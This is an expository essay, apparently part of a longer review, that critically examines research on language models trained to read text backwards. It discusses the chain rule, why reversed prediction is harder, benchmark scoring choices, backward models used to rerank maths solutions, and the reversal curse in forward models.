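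The chain rule applies here because both models get exactly the same strings and one reads them backwards, so they have the same minimum of 17.64 nats. Luo and colleagues object that experiments of this kind reverse the logic of a problem and not the order of its tokens, which would make the chain rule inapplicable. That objection would be fair for a study that trained one model on "factors, then product" and another on "product, then factors", each written normally.

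Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two reasons a backward model can fall short. There may be no setting of its parameters that represents the right answer, or training may fail to find a good setting that exists. They think factoring is an example of the first, because a modest network that could factor large numbers would be an efficient factoring method, and nobody is known to have one. The numbers in their experiment are too small to prove that. A laptop can factor a ten-digit number in an instant by trying every prime up to 100,000. There are also only 46 million pairs of these primes, so the 100 million training examples must have repeated many of them. The experiment shows only that a network of this size, trained in this way, learned to multiply fairly well and didn't learn to factor.

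### Why undoing a simple rule is usually less simple

Web pages contain very few products of primes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues use a more general idea than factoring, sparsity, to explain the gap in ordinary text. A rule is sparse if each part of its output depends on only a few parts of its input.

Take four bits, each 0 or 1, and a rule that turns them into four others, where 1 + 1 counts as 0:

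y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄

Suppose that every text in some artificial language is a random x followed by its y. A forward model never needs more than two bits of x to predict a bit of y. A backward model reads y and then has to predict x₄ before anything else. Adding up all four equations makes everything on the right cancel except x₄:

x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄

The backward model needs every bit of y for that one prediction. If y had thirty bits instead of four, the backward model would need all thirty, while the forward model would still need at most two at a time.

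Such a rule can be written as a square table of ones and zeros that shows which inputs each output depends on. This one has 7 ones out of 16, and its inverse has 10. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked random 30-by-30 tables and found that the inverse of a table with few ones generally had many more, levelling off at about half of the entries. Running the rule in reverse loses no information, but each prediction depends on more inputs, so a learner has more to discover.

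They then tested whether sparse rules are easier for networks to learn. Models trained on 25-bit rules tended to end with higher losses when the rule had more ones, but results were erratic for the sparsest rules, where a model could spend a long time stuck on one missing bit. In another experiment, a forward and a backward model both learned a sparse 20-bit rule, and the backward one took much longer. The researchers then altered a few entries in the rule and gave each model 400 more training steps to adapt. After six alterations, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. After two alterations, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

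This explains why a gap might exist, but not why it should favour the forward direction in every language. Papadopoulos and colleagues offer a story about three speakers to explain the direction. Alice and Bob share a language and predict it forwards, as people do. Alice wants to teach Bob a new variety of it from examples, and she can succeed only if the change is sparse in the forward direction. Carol is an alien who predicts backwards. The same change is usually less sparse in that direction, so she finds it harder to learn. Over many generations of speakers like Alice and Bob, languages would accumulate changes that are simpler forwards than backwards.

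The sparsity explanation is plausible, and it correctly predicts that text is harder to predict backwards. It also fits the finding that the gap widens as models see more context, if the complicated backward dependencies stretch over long distances. But nobody has measured the sparsity of English in either direction, and it isn't obvious how to. The experiments show that sparse rules produce a gap in strings of random bits, but it is still a guess that text contains enough such rules to explain the gap found there.

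With the bit strings, a random table of ones and zeros is enough to make a backward model learn more slowly, even though no intelligence is involved. This counts against one idea that came out of the study. According to EPFL, the researchers link the asymmetry to intelligent agents processing information, and think it might help to detect intelligence or life. The study lists this only among its open questions.

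### Is the left side of a text more informative?

*LEDOM*, the report on backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, found that they learned more slowly than matching forward models and ended with higher losses. It attributes this to the forward direction of causes, grammar and arguments in natural language, which it says makes the text before a token more informative about it, on average, than the text after. In symbols, the claim is that the conditional entropy H(xₜ | everything before) is lower on average than H(xₜ | everything after).

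The chain rule implies that the true forward and backward entropies add up to the same total over a whole text, so their averages must be equal too. *LEDOM* claims otherwise, just after stating that both directions have the same theoretical optimum.

An earlier word and a later one give the same amount of information about each other, but it is natural to think the earlier word gives more, because individual cases seem to show this. Suppose a story introduces a character by one of 1,000 equally common names, half of them women's, and later refers to the character as "she" or "he". Going forwards, the name settles the pronoun, whereas going backwards, "she" still leaves 500 possible names.

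The total loss over both words is the same in either direction. Forwards, the loss is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, on the name and zero on the pronoun. Backwards, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the pronoun and ln 500, or 6.21 nats, on the name, which also adds up to 6.91 (6.90 from the rounded figures). Seeing "she" reduces the backward predictor's loss on the name by 0.69 nats, and seeing the name reduces the forward predictor's loss on the pronoun by the same amount. For any two words, seeing either one changes the loss on the other equally.

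The claim can be defended if it is limited to particular learners, since a network of limited size and training may well find left context more *usable* even though it contains no more information. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention a theory from 2020, called V-information, that measures how much information a given class of predictors can extract. Under that measure the two directions can differ. But "more usable" then just means that forward models reach a lower loss, which doesn't explain why they do. The factoring and sparsity arguments at least offer a possible explanation. *LEDOM* proposes that a backward model has to infer earlier context from less structured material, and an appendix states this more cautiously than the main text, as a hypothesis.

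### Scrambling costs far more than reversing

Reversing a text leaves every token beside its original neighbours. A permuted control separates them by putting the tokens of every text into one fixed scrambled order before training a model on the result. Like reversal, this doesn't change the minimum possible loss, so any rise in loss shows how much the network had relied on neighbouring tokens being close together.

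An experiment from January 2024 had already suggested that this matters. Noam Chomsky and other linguists had claimed that language models learn "impossible" languages, ones that no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. To test this claim, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of a collection of about 100 million words of English (*Mission: Impossible Language Models*, 2024). In one version they reversed every sentence, and in another only the part after a randomly placed marker. In others they shuffled the tokens, either differently for each sentence or in the same way for all sentences of the same length.

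Models trained on reversed sentences came much closer to the perplexity of their matching control than models trained on shuffled sentences did. The random shuffle gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles. Kallini and colleagues also shuffled tokens only within windows of three, five or ten tokens, and the larger windows, which moved tokens farther, did more harm. Putting all the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones was among the least harmful changes. That order separates immediate neighbours but puts tokens that were two places apart side by side.

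The random shuffle isn't a fair comparison because it adds uncertainty. Ten different tokens can come in 3.6 million orders, so shuffling them randomly can add as much as 15.1 nats of unavoidable loss. The fixed shuffles add no uncertainty, since anyone who knew the rule could restore the sentence. Their higher perplexity therefore reflects a failure to learn.

Luo and colleagues list this study among those that left out the start marker, which could have made reversal look harder than it is. Without the marker, the forward model does not have to predict a sentence's first word, which is hard because it could be almost anything, while the backward model does not have to predict the end of the sentence, which is easy because it is very often a full stop. The reversed models came close to the control anyway, so correcting the error could only strengthen the contrast between reversal and shuffling.

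Luo and colleagues' own permuted models did not have this problem, because each whole passage was scrambled in the same way, with the start marker in place. The forward models' advantage over the permuted models was 2.06 to 2.38 standard deviations, depending on size, while their advantage over the backward models was at most 0.67. On the bell-curve assumption, a forward model would do better than a permuted one on at least 98 passages in 100. The backward models beat the permuted models by nearly as much as the forward models did.

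Scrambling makes text much harder to predict because useful context is no longer in a consistent position. In a forward or backward model, the token just before the current one is useful everywhere in the text, so the network can learn once to look there. After a scramble, the useful neighbour of one token may be 600 places back, that of the next token 40 places back, and that of a third may not have appeared yet. The network has to learn roughly a thousand separate facts about position before it can use even the most common phrases. Kallini and colleagues use the term "information locality" for the tendency of words that help to predict each other to appear close together.

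Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this in attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token. Their forward and backward models both gave extra weight to the nearest tokens and to those at the far end of the window. In the permuted models, attention was more evenly spread, especially in the early and middle layers, and mostly declined with distance. In *Backwards Compatible*, Luo and Love call attention biases "the culprit" for the differences in perplexity. That is reasonable for the permuted models, though the researchers didn't alter the attention patterns to see whether the losses would change, and the patterns may result from the difficulty of predicting permuted text as much as cause it. Attention biases explain the gap between forward and backward models less well, because those models had very similar attention patterns.

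### What a gap of one per cent could hide

Reversing the text therefore raises a model's loss by a few per cent at most, while breaking up neighbouring tokens raises it far more. A model that does sophisticated inference would also do much worse on scrambled text, because it has to recognise words and phrases before it can infer anything from them. The scores therefore can't support sequential continuity, the view that models depend on which words stand together and hardly at all on which way an argument runs.

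The small directional gap also doesn't show that reasoning works equally well both ways, because it is an average over every token, and most tokens in a web page are articles, word endings and the second halves of familiar phrases. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a real inference, and a backward model matches the forward one everywhere else but has 2 nats more loss on each of those tokens. Its average loss would be 0.02 nats higher, almost exactly the gap that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured in English. An extra 0.02 nats on every token would produce the same average. The average therefore can't show whether a backward model reasons nearly as well as a forward one or has lost the ability entirely.

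## Can models trained backwards still answer reasoning questions?

On some multiple-choice tests, backward models choose the right answer at least as often as forward models. They do much worse when they have to write out the solution to a maths problem or a working program. Neither result is a clean measure of reasoning, because a backward model reads the end of a text first and its performance depends heavily on how researchers present the question.

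### Choosing an answer by predicting the question

The broadest comparison comes from Apple, where Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained forward and backward models on the same 350 billion tokens of web text. One pair had 2 billion parameters and another had 8 billion. A third pair, also with 2 billion, learned from a different collection. (The paper later took the title *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction*.)

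A forward model can answer a multiple-choice question without generating any text. The test software puts each choice after the question and records the log probability the model assigns to it. The software then divides this by the length of the choice, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they contain more tokens.

A backward model reads the answer before the question, so it can't supply that probability directly. Bayes' rule offers a way round:

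log P(answer | question) = log P(question | answer) + log P(answer) − log P(question)

The last term is the same for every choice, so it can't affect the ranking. The middle term, the prior, is the log probability of the answer text without the question. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping the prior, with and without an adjustment for length, and tried dropping it. Dropping it gave the best average score, so they did that in their main results. The backward model therefore picks the choice that makes the question most probable.

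| Accuracy, per cent | Guessing | Forward, 2B | Backward, 2B | Forward, 8B | Backward, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 25 | 27.96 | 31.49 | 29.95 | 31.03 |
| OpenbookQA | 25 | 42.40 | 44.40 | 45.00 | 48.40 |
| TruthfulQA | varies | 24.36 | 28.76 | 24.97 | 31.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 42.92 | 45.13 | 39.15 | 44.96 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 42.78 | 42.22 | 44.58 | 43.50 |
| MMLU | 25 | 34.57 | 34.35 | 38.90 | 37.11 |
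| MathQA | 20 | 26.80 | 24.86 | 28.77 | 25.33 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 60.93 | 54.85 | 65.75 | 54.70 |
| ARC | about 25 | 60.65 | 52.31 | 68.29 | 56.22 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 60.57 | 44.34 | 71.60 | 49.22 |
| PIQA | 50 | 74.48 | 57.13 | 77.80 | 59.14 |

(For the smaller backward model on HellaSwag, the study's main results give 42.22. That seems to be a misprint, because the stated drop of 26.78 per cent and a second set of results both fit 44.34.)

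The backward models scored higher than the forward models on the first four tests and lower on the other seven. Some of the leads are small. OpenbookQA has 500 questions, so a lead of two points is ten questions. But on every test, the same direction won in all three pairs of models, which would be very unlikely if the differences were noise. Averaged over the eleven tests, the forward model was ahead by 3.5 points at 2 billion parameters and by 4.9 at 8 billion.

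Some of the heavy losses are unsurprising. The task in HellaSwag is to pick which of four endings best continues a passage, and that is almost exactly what a forward model learns to do. A backward model instead has to score each ending by how well it predicts the passage before it.

The two tests that come closest to reasoning are LogiQA (logic problems) and MathQA (maths word problems). The backward models did better than the forward models on one and worse on the other, but no model was far above guessing on either. The forward models had so little reasoning ability that the comparison can hardly show whether reversal destroys it. Zhang and colleagues say that most such questions mainly involve retrieving knowledge and basic reasoning.

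### How the scoring rule can pick the winner

Zhang and colleagues suggest that backward models benefit from avoiding surface-form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. In their example, the question is "Who barks?", the choices are "dog" and "cat", and the model's vocabulary contains only "dog", "puppy" and "cat". The forward model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". The two words for the right animal total 0.6, but "puppy" isn't one of the choices, so the model picks "cat" over "dog".

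The backward model gives the question a probability of 0.9 after "dog" and 0.4 after "cat", so it picks "dog". But its priors are 0.2 for "dog", 0.2 for "puppy" and 0.6 for "cat". If the software multiplies by these priors, "dog" gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "cat" gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the backward model picks "cat", the same mistake the forward model makes.

The two models in this example imply the same probabilities for the answers. The backward model's products are 0.18 for "dog", 0.18 for "puppy" and 0.24 for "cat". Dividing each by their sum gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which are the forward model's probabilities. The models' scores differ only because the backward model's score leaves out the prior. A forward model can leave it out too, by dividing each answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question. "Dog" then scores 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and "cat" scores 0.4/0.6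 = 0.67, so the forward model also picks "dog".

Zhang and colleagues scored their forward models only by length-adjusted probability, so their main comparison varies the scoring rule as well as the training direction. For one of the 2-billion-parameter backward models, they report results under all three scoring rules. With the prior and a length adjustment, the model kept its lead on LogiQA, but its TruthfulQA score fell to 24.36, matching the forward model's. It fell behind on OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA and moved slightly ahead on Social IQA. With the prior and no length adjustment, it scored below the forward model on all eleven tests.

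Of the four backward wins, only the one on LogiQA also holds under another rule, and it holds under just one of the other two. TruthfulQA shows why the prior might matter so much. People often answer its questions with a popular falsehood, and a widely repeated answer tends to have a high prior. A rule that ignores the prior removes some of the advantage this gives the falsehood.

The scoring rule can also lower the backward model's score. In PIQA, a model must choose which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal. The backward model scored 57.13 without the prior but 70.76 with the prior and a length adjustment, which cuts the forward model's lead from 17 points to less than four. Some of PIQA's wrong methods may sound odd even without the question, which would make the prior a useful clue.

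Surface-form competition can't explain why backward models lose on most tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that the direction with the lower conditional entropy is more accurate. Working backwards should then be better when a model is less uncertain about the question given the answer than about the answer given the question. They estimated these entropies by having each model write a single ten-token continuation for each test item. Lower entropy usually went with higher accuracy, but CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, two of the four tests where backward models won, were exceptions. They acknowledge that a single sample gives a rough estimate.

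### Multiplying and dividing four-digit numbers

To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models only on multiplication. The training text contained nearly all 100 million products of two numbers with up to four digits, written like "1928 × 0082 = 00158096". They held out 1,000 equations for testing. Each test item offered the right product and three wrong ones that each differed from it in one digit, such as 00157096, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

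The forward model got 99.81 per cent right. The backward model, which scored each product by how well it predicted the two factors, got 59.71 per cent.

One possible reason is that different pairs of numbers can have the same product. Given only the product, a perfect predictor would still have an average uncertainty of 1.49 nats about the factors, equivalent to choosing among four or five equally likely pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by also giving the backward model the second factor and scoring only the first. This turned the task into division, which has a unique answer, but accuracy rose only to 60.93 per cent. They conclude that the difficulty of the computation probably still matters.

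The multiple-choice score of 60.93 per cent understates how well the model divides. When it could write the missing factor freely, it was right 82.1 per cent of the time, against 90.4 per cent for the forward model writing the product freely. The gap between the models was 8 points, compared with 39 on multiple choice.

In the multiple-choice version, the factors stay the same while the product changes, so the backward model has to score how likely 1928 is as the answer to 157,096 divided by 82, even though that division has no whole-number answer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the wrong products can't be made from any two numbers in the range, so they never appeared in the training text. Given a wrong product, the model still wrote the original factor 30.2 per cent of the time. It may be treating the wrong product as the nearby right one, which would give the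 two similar scores.

A second version of the experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues trained another pair of models on equations written the other way round, such as "00158096 = 1928 × 0082". The backward model now had the factors first and only needed to multiply them, and it got every test item right. The forward model had to find the factors from the product, and it scored 97.82 per cent.

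Going from product to factors therefore scored 59.71 per cent in one layout and 97.82 in the other. The order of the digits differs too, but what the models had to compare probably matters more. In the second layout, the forward model compared several pairs of factors for one genuine product. In the first, the backward model compared one pair of factors across several products, most of them impossible. (Choosing among four pairs is also much easier than finding the factors unaided, which the network trained on products of primes never learned to do.)

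Luo and colleagues object that such experiments reverse logic and not token order. Here, that objection applies only to comparisons of loss between the two layouts, because the chain rule has no implications for accuracy.

The experiment shows that a backward network can multiply well if it reads the factors first, and that division is somewhat harder to learn than multiplication. It also casts doubt on the eleven benchmark results, because they were scored by keeping the question fixed and varying the answer, a method that worked very badly here. A backward model may have learned enough to distinguish a right answer from a near miss and still give them almost the same score.

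### Two versions of the same abstract

A test called BrainBench avoids that problem because forward and backward models can be scored on it in the same way. Each of its 200 items pairs a published abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which neuroscientists have changed the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases", while keeping the abstract coherent. The model chooses the version with the lower perplexity. Since this depends only on the probability of a whole passage, perfect forward and backward models would always make the same choice.

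In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, from 124 to 774 million parameters, on twenty years of neuroscience papers. For the backward models, they reversed the papers letter by letter and built a separate tokenizer. The backward models were slightly more accurate than the forward models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). In both directions, the smallest models matched the average of 171 human experts and the largest beat it.

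In 2025, Luo and colleagues used BrainBench to test the forward and backward models from their corrected experiment, in which both used the same tokenizer and start marker. They again found no significant effect of training direction (p = 0.19).

The correction did overturn another result. In 2024, backward models had agreed less than forward models with the experts about which items were hard, with an average correlation of 0.05 compared with 0.13. With the corrected set-up, the correlations were 0.10 for backward models and 0.12 for forward models, too close to distinguish. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, with an average correlation of 0.74, so both kinds seem to rely on similar clues.

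The title of the 2024 paper says that the models "perform equivalently", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. With 200 items, one model's accuracy has a standard error of about three points, so the result could easily be non-significant even if the models differed modestly.

It's also unclear how much reasoning BrainBench requires. A model might infer from the methods what the experiment should have found, or it might have learned that damage to a certain brain region usually appears near the word "impaired". Either could lead it to assign lower perplexity to the right version. Luo, Ramscar and Love take the backward models' success as evidence that transformers extract patterns from any sufficiently structured input, and they warn against treating them as models of human language processing. They add that this doesn't make transformers mere "stochastic parrots".

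### When a backward model has to write the solution

Multiple-choice scoring doesn't require a model to write its own answer. *LEDOM* also tested whether models could do this, using backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and matching forward models. All were trained on 435 billion tokens, including about 103 billion from mathematical texts and 48 billion from computer code.

The larger backward model did very badly. It solved 1.74 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, compared with 16.83 per cent for the forward model. On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, it wrote 2 correct programs out of 164 (1.22 per cent), compared with 22 (13.41 per cent) for the forward model.

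To give maths questions to a model that reads backwards, the researchers reversed the tokens within the question, the working and the answer, but kept those three parts in their usual order. The model read the question from its last token to its first, then wrote the working and the answer, each also from last token to first.

The whole sequence, in normal reading order, corresponds to a document that gives the answer first, then the working, then the question. One of LEDOM's sample prompts, reversed for human readers, begins "146 is the answer of the following question", continues with a calculation about baskets of fruit, and ends by asking how many fruits there are.

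Very few documents look like that. A textbook normally gives the question, then the working, then the answer, so a backward model trained on textbooks learns to start from the answer, go back through the working and predict the question. In a published example, LEDOM did this well. Given the text "She eats 3 eggs every day", followed by a calculation that reached 21 eggs a week, it wrote a question about a cat that loves eggs. In the benchmark, the model is instead given the question and has to produce the answer.

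The layout also makes the working nearly useless, because the model writes it from the last token and so has to give the final result before doing any of the calculation. In one GSM8K problem, for example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. In its printed attempt, LEDOM began with the closing sentence, which gave Janet's earnings as 16 dollars a day. Moving back towards the start, it then wrote that she sells 8 eggs and that 8 × 2 = 16, and finally that she makes 3 − 1 = 2 dollars per egg.

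The arithmetic is correct, but the 8 and the 3 − 1 are unrelated to the question. The model generated 16 first and then wrote a calculation that gives that result.

The forward model could work through a problem before giving its answer, while the backward model had to answer first. The gap between 1.74 and 16.83 per cent therefore combines the effects of direction and of answering first. Making the forward model answer before its working could help separate the two. So could giving the backward model examples that state the conclusion before its grounds, such as "She makes 18 dollars, which is 9 × 2, and the 9 is 16 − 3 − 4." A backward model would write the 4, 3 and 16 first, then the 9, and finally the 18. *LEDOM*'s benchmark results include neither comparison.

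The unfamiliar layout can't fully explain the maths gap. The prompts for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also put the answer before the question in reading order, yet the 7-billion-parameter backward model answered 39.06 per cent correctly, against 57.28 for the forward model. A few examples in the prompt were evidently enough to teach it what to do. But trivia questions don't need any working, and GSM8K's maths problems do. On GSM8K, the backward model scored the same at both sizes, while the forward model's score rose from 2.96 to 16.83 per cent, as we would expect if only the forward model could use its working. The format probably accounts for a large part of the maths gap, but nobody has measured how much.

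*LEDOM* attributes the poor results on code to the structure of programs, in which each line depends on earlier ones. A backward model has to write "return total" before it has written the loop that calculates the total. This explanation is plausible, but the layout is unusual here too, because the task description comes after the program.

*LEDOM*'s explanation of the trivia scores is less convincing. It argues that factual sentences name a thing before describing it, as in "Paris is the capital of France", so a backward model has to predict the thing from its description. But the question "What is the capital of France?" requires the same prediction, so this sentence order should help the backward model.

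Several of the other scores are not very informative. *LEDOM* calls its smaller model competitive on OpenBookQA because it scored 24.80 per cent and the forward model 23.00, but guessing would score 25. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the larger backward model scored only 37.77 per cent. About 62 per cent of the correct answers in BoolQ are "yes", so always answering "no" would score about 38. The model was probably answering "no" almost every time, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring more than a failure to understand the passages.

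### Using a backward model to check a forward one

A model that is good at predicting questions from answers might be useful as a judge. *LEDOM* credits this idea to earlier work in which a small reverse model ranked a forward model's answers without labelled examples.

In *LEDOM*'s version, a forward model writes 64 solutions to a maths problem. The backward model, after some extra training on mathematical reasoning, reads each solution and calculates how probable the original question is. The software combines this with the forward model's own probability and selects the solution with the best total:

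score = (1 − λ) log P(solution | question) + λ log P(question | solution)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the backward model. *LEDOM* gives the example of a problem about a download that has to restart partway through. The solution that the forward model ranked highest left out the restart. The backward model gave this solution a low score because a question that mentions a restart is improbable after a solution that doesn't.

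The largest gain was on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, where the model DeepSeekMath went from 12.5 to 27.5 per cent. On AIME 2024, a harder set of only 30 problems, the largest gain was QwenMath's, from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent, which is an increase from five correct answers to seven. The gains on larger tests were smaller. On GSM8K, DeepSeekMath rose from 81.8 to 84.1 per cent and QwenMath rose from 95.6 to 96.1.

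These gains are relative to greedy decoding, in which the forward model writes one solution, always taking the most probable next token. For DeepSeekMath on AMC, greedy decoding did worse than picking one of the 64 solutions at random, which was right 18.6 per cent of the time, so the ranking contributed about 9 of the 15 points gained. A third model, OpenMath2, gained nothing over greedy decoding on AMC. When the researchers used the backward score to choose among partial solutions after every step, OpenMath2 solved two AIME problems, compared with three under greedy decoding.

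*LEDOM* compares its method only with greedy decoding and random choice. Two alternatives that take little extra compute are picking the most common final answer among the 64 solutions and ranking the solutions by the forward model's probability alone. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much of the improvement needed a backward model.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to doubt that the backward model is needed. If both models had perfect probabilities, the score would equal log P(solution | question) − λ log P(solution), plus a constant. The backward model would only penalise solutions that are probable whatever the question. A forward model can calculate the same penalty by scoring each solution without the question, just as it could correct for the prior in the "dog" and "cat" example. Real models are imperfect, so a separately trained backward model may catch mistakes that the forward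 model misses, but a second forward model might do the same.

*LEDOM* also gives a proof that its method penalises faulty reasoning. The proof assumes that a faulty solution makes the question harder to predict than a correct one does, and that the forward model assigns the two solutions about the same probability. The conclusion follows immediately from these assumptions, but the first is the one that needs evidence.

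The download example suggests that the method is best at checking whether a solution takes account of everything in the question. A solution that mentions every detail but contains a multiplication error might predict the question almost as well as a correct one. Still, a model that solved under 2 per cent of GSM8K problems itself could, after extra training, help to choose among the solutions of models that solved more than 80 per cent.

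### No backward model has learned to write long chains of thought

Much of the mathematical skill of today's strongest models comes from extra training on long chains of thought. As of October 2026, no backward model seems to have been trained this way.

The phrase "backward reasoning" can be misleading, because a model can reason from conclusion to premises while still predicting tokens from left to right. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) trains forward models to reason from a problem's goal towards the given facts. It reports an average accuracy at least 1.8 per cent higher than that of other models with about 1.5 billion parameters. It also reports that a 14-billion-parameter version determined when to reason backwards without being told. *BayesPrompt* (2026) does define a true backward model, but it is about constructing readable prompts.

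Existing backward models are also small. Of the two largest in these studies, one has 7 billion parameters and trained on 435 billion tokens, and the other has 8 billion and trained on 350 billion. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is two years old, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Measured roughly, as parameters times tokens, its training took about 2,000 times as much computation as that of *LEDOM*'s larger model.

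The forward models in these comparisons were themselves poor at reasoning, and their size is only part of the reason. The larger of *LEDOM*'s forward models solves 16.83 per cent of GSM8K, while QwenMath, which also has 7 billion parameters, solves 95.6 per cent. Nobody has yet given a backward model the training that makes a forward model good at reasoning.

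## What does it show when a forward model fails on reversed material?

Most reversal tests use an existing forward model rather than training a new one. They reverse the text the model reads, a question about a fact it has learned, or the direction in which it has to solve a problem. Forward models often do badly on these tests and sometimes score zero. Such a failure might mean that the model can't draw inferences, but it might also mean that the model has had no practice with reversed material, or that training stored a fact in a way that lets only one kind of question retrieve it.

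### Text that runs from the last token to the first

In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that publicly available models "cannot understand" reversed text. They reversed the token order of whole documents in English, German, Korean and Arabic, and used them to train Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They started some runs from Meta's trained model and others from random weights, training the latter on text in both directions.

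The finished model's loss on reversed text started high and fell within a few training steps, but it stayed above the loss on ordinary text for the rest of the run. A higher learning rate and a second pass through the data made the reverse loss fall faster but hardly any further. When training started from random weights, the forward and reverse losses were almost identical in all four languages. A model with 1.1 billion parameters gave the same result in English.

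Yu and colleagues tracked the loss and never asked a model what a reversed passage meant, so their experiment does not show that a forward model "cannot understand" reversed text. The three-word machine understands nothing in either direction, and it also has a high loss on its own output reversed. The loss fell quickly with practice, which suggests that much of the difficulty was unfamiliarity.

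The matching curves are consistent with the 0.5 to 3 per cent gap in loss that other researchers have measured between forward and backward models. At a loss of 3 nats, even a 3 per cent gap is less than a tenth of a nat, which is easy to miss on a graph of a whole training run.

Yu and colleagues then compared the two losses document by document on English text from seven sources. The differences clustered around zero, and more than half of the documents were easier to predict backwards. This tendency was stronger in books and scientific papers than in web pages. For example, an article about ladybugs in the garden was easier to predict backwards, while a software manual page that keeps repeating the same description of a command was easier to predict forwards. Yu and colleagues suggest that coherent writing may favour reverse prediction because the model works from known outcomes back to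 their origins.

That explanation is doubtful because the chain rule holds for every document. The differences must come from what the network failed to learn, or from how the scoring treats the first and last tokens.

Comparing forward and reverse prediction does seem to pick out better prose. Llama 2 scored 45.29 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before Yu and colleagues trained it further. Its score rose to 46.24 after training on the billion tokens that most favoured reverse prediction, but fell to 43.57 after a random billion and to 41.38 after the billion that most favoured forward prediction. Most of the advantage over random text therefore came from avoiding a drop in score.

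### A fact that answers only one question

The reversal curse is a more serious failure, because the question is in ordinary English and the model has demonstrably learned the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented 30 people and always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 they put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in 30 wordings and trained GPT-3 models on the sentences. A third group of 30 people appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed.

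They then asked about the first two groups in wordings that the models had not seen. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Per cent correct | Question in the trained order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name came first in training | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description came first in training | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50.0 is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

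A model could score zero and still give the right name a higher probability than other names, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities. Given a description, the models rated the right name no more likely than another name from the same training set. In one run of the largest model, the average log probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one. Across four model sizes and three runs of each, no statistical test found a difference. Expanding the training set to 40,000 documents didn't help a small GPT-3 either.

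Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified a parent 79 per cent of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33 per cent of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

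The celebrity result is weaker evidence than the result for invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts GPT-4's training text contained, or in which order. Berglund and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may also have been trained not to reveal information about private individuals. To check this, they tested Llama models that had not been trained to behave as assistants, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

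### Why a training step works in one direction

A model could be just a table of scores, with a row for every cue and a column for every possible answer. It gets probabilities by exponentiating the scores in a row and dividing each exponential by their sum. In the row for "Marta Oller", the possible answers are three bridges, all with a score of 0, so each has a probability of 1/3.

Now train the table on "Marta Oller designed the Calder bridge". With a step size of 1, the usual training rule raises the Calder bridge's score by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3. Its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.58. The table also has a row for the cue "Calder bridge", with three engineers in it, but no number in that row affected the loss, so the rule leaves them all alone. After a million more steps on the same sentence, the table would be certain about what Oller designed and would still give her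 a probability of 1/3 as the bridge's designer. (A backward model, such as *LEDOM*'s, would learn the opposite link from the same sentence.)

A real network uses the same parameters for many facts, so a change for one question could help with another. The model gives right and random names equal probabilities, which shows that very little carries over. Berglund and colleagues sketch the same explanation and call the update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B.

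*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes a related possible cause. When a forward model learns to predict B from A, the tokens of B are not yet in its context, so the step doesn't update the model's representation of them. This is only roughly true when B is a long description, because its first words are in the context while the model predicts the later ones.

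Experiments on small transformers trained on made-up pairs suggest that no single design choice causes the reversal curse. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), the curse appeared with different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers, name lengths and ways of marking position.

GPT-3 could reverse facts that were in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave it each statement in one order, after three worked examples, and asked for it in the other. Accuracy was between 96.67 and 100 per cent at all four model sizes, the smallest of which had 350 million parameters. Because both names are in the prompt, the model doesn't need a stored link from one to the other. If the question is "Who designed the Calder bridge?", attention can match "Calder bridge" to its earlier appearance and retrieve the name beside it.

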